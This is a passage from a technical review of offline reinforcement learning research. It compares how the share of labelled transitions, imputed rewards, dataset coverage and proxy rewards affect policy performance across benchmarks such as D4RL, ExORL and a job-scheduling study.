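Zero is the correct label for a failure, so the labels were most accurate in the 5% setting, where the policy was worst. Accurate labels could not make up for data with little useful behaviour. Training on the labelled data alone gave 33.4%, so the extra data may have made the policy worse in the 5% setting, although the 21.4% result there is uncertain by 16 points either way.

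The experiment may also have changed the amount of data. Before filtering, the success share was 0.1% for opening a drawer and 99.2% for closing a door. If filtering only discarded data and was done separately for each task, reaching a 50% success share on the drawer task would leave about 0.2% of the transitions, and reaching 5% on the door task would leave less than 1%. Yu and colleagues don't report the sizes of the filtered datasets.

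A low share of successful data does not always hurt performance. In AntMaze, only 4.3% of the data shared between tasks was successful in the medium maze and 1.6% in the large one. UDS still scored slightly higher than training on the labelled data alone, with 26.5% against 21.6% in the medium maze and 14.2% against 13.3% in the large one. Both differences are well within the reported uncertainty.

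### Changing the share of labelled transitions

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imputed Rewards*, Romeo and Bagdanov (2024) kept the rewards for 1% of the transitions in nine D4RL datasets and trained a small network to fill in the other 99%. TD3+BC scored 9.2 on average when trained on the labelled 1% alone and 68.5 with the imputed rewards. The average for IQL rose from 11.5 to 48.8.

Those gains overstate what the labels contributed, because the 1% baseline also discards 99% of the transitions. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning*, note that labelled data alone often covers only a narrow range of states and actions. A better test of the labels compares imputed with true rewards on the full data. The table averages results across the three robots for each type of data.

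| Data | TD3+BC, true | TD3+BC, imputed | IQL, true | IQL, imputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 63.8 | 63.1 | 64.0 | 50.3 |
| Medium-replay | 62.4 | 55.4 | 70.9 | 35.5 |
| Medium-expert | 99.6 | 86.9 | 95.9 | 60.7 |

On medium data, which come from a single policy, imputation barely lowered TD3+BC's score. The loss rose to 7.0 points on medium-replay and 12.7 on medium-expert, which mix several policies. IQL lost between 13.7 and 35.4 points, so conclusions from TD3+BC would not hold for it. Part of these losses could come from differences in how the experiments were run, since Romeo and Bagdanov took the true-reward scores from an earlier paper. They also didn't try replacing the imputed rewards on the 99% with zeros, which would have shown whether they were needed at all.

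*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* has a cleaner design because it keeps the transitions fixed and varies only the choice and number of labels.

How much careful selection helps depends on the target return. To reach 80% of the full-label return on HalfCheetah, random selection needed labels for 0.36% of states and SURE needed 0.30%, so the choice of method hardly mattered. At 95%, SURE needed about a tenth as many labels as random selection. On Maze2D-Medium, SURE's advantage shrank as the target rose, from about 24-fold at 80% to 11-fold at 95%. Evaluators should therefore plot the full curve of return against labels rather than report a single label budget.

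### The case for wide coverage

The case for collecting diverse data is strong when the reward is correct. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* explains that if the logging policy never visits a region that the best policy would visit, no algorithm can reliably improve on the logging policy there.

In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) tested this with a procedure called ExORL. They collected a million transitions per dataset with exploration methods that ignore the task, relabelled them with a known task reward, and trained five learners offline. Policies trained on a single exploratory dataset for a simulated walker nearly solved standing and walking and made some progress at running.

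Averaged over four tasks, exploratory data improved the score by 106% compared with a log from an agent that had trained only to stand. A further experiment mixed the two kinds of data in different proportions, keeping the total at a million transitions. On tasks other than the one the logged agent had trained for, 25% exploratory data worked nearly as well as 100%. This result is for TD3, a learner designed for online use that has no mechanism for keeping its policy close to the data. TD3+BC and behaviour cloning gained much less from the mixture.

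Broader exploration wasn't always better. On a reaching task, random actions produced better data than the exploration methods, which spent time moving the arm outside its workspace.

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) varied the amounts of data used to learn the values and the policy across 15,488 training runs. In separate experiments, they added noise to expert behaviour, which made the actions worse but widened coverage and generally improved performance. They recommend prioritising coverage over the quality of the logged actions, particularly around states the best policy is likely to visit.

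They also found that the choice of learner can obscure the benefit of coverage. On ExORL's walker data, AWR scored 99, while a method that follows the gradient of the same value function, with a term that keeps it near the data, scored 191. AWR only reweights logged actions, so it makes less use of the values. For the same reason, a coverage test that relies on AWR might miss a harmful interaction.

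### The case against assuming that wide coverage is safe

All the rewards in those two studies were correct. Diverse data also gives a policy more ways to collect a wrong reward. ExORL's best learner on exploratory data did not use pessimism, which is what made wrong rewards harmless in the experiments of Li and colleagues. Wide data can therefore make pessimism unnecessary when rewards are correct, but dropping it removes the protection against wrong rewards. This is an inference, because Yarats and colleagues did not test wrong rewards.

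The closest recent test comes from van Remmerden and colleagues, who trained policies to schedule factory jobs. They scored each schedule by how much longer it took, in percent, than the best known one. The normal reward for a step is minus the time it adds to the schedule. They compared this with a proxy reward, which gave −1 for every step that added time, however much it added, and a sparse reward, which gave the total time only at the end.

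The sparse reward is a potential-based change to the normal reward. Because the task is undiscounted, the two rewards give every schedule the same total, apart from a constant. Any loss from using the sparse reward therefore reflects harder learning, whereas the proxy changes the objective. The table gives the increase in score relative to the normal reward.

| Source of the data | Trajectories per problem | SACo | Loss with proxy | Loss with sparse reward |
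|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scheduling rules | 16 | 1.0 | 7.9 | 1.8 |
| Genetic algorithm | 200 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| Both | 216 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Random choices | 100 | 7.7 | 8.9 | 2.1 |

Coverage was an advantage with the normal reward. Across the main experiments, SACo had a rank correlation of −0.95 with the score, and the proposed method did best on random data. With the proxy reward, performance fell most on random data, as predicted.

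However, the evidence for that interaction is weak. The loss was 3.2 points larger with random data than with the genetic algorithm's data, with a standard error of about 2 if the reported spreads are standard deviations over four seeds. The losses also do not rise steadily with coverage, since the narrowest dataset had the second-largest loss. The datasets also differ in size, but size can't explain everything, because the random data had half as many trajectories as the genetic algorithm's data and 2.6 times as many distinct pairs. When the policies could sample 100 schedules and keep the best, random data still had the largest loss with the proxy, but the simple rules' data had the largest loss with the sparse reward.

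No published experiment seems to test different rewards at different levels of dataset coverage on OGBench, a benchmark for policies that take a goal as an input. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relabels its data with the environment's own reward instead of a label that depends on matching the index of a particular state. But it makes the same change for every algorithm and task, so its results cannot isolate the effect of the relabelling.

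For now, the general claim that wide coverage makes a wrong reward more dangerous rests mainly on the argument about in-support policies and on the Hopper results for zero labels. The argument shows that this can happen, as it does in D2, but how often it happens on real tasks is unknown. Narrowing the data to protect against bad labels would also discard behaviour that a correct reward could use. It is better to widen the data, fix the labels that fail, and repeat the comparison whenever a new source is added to the log.
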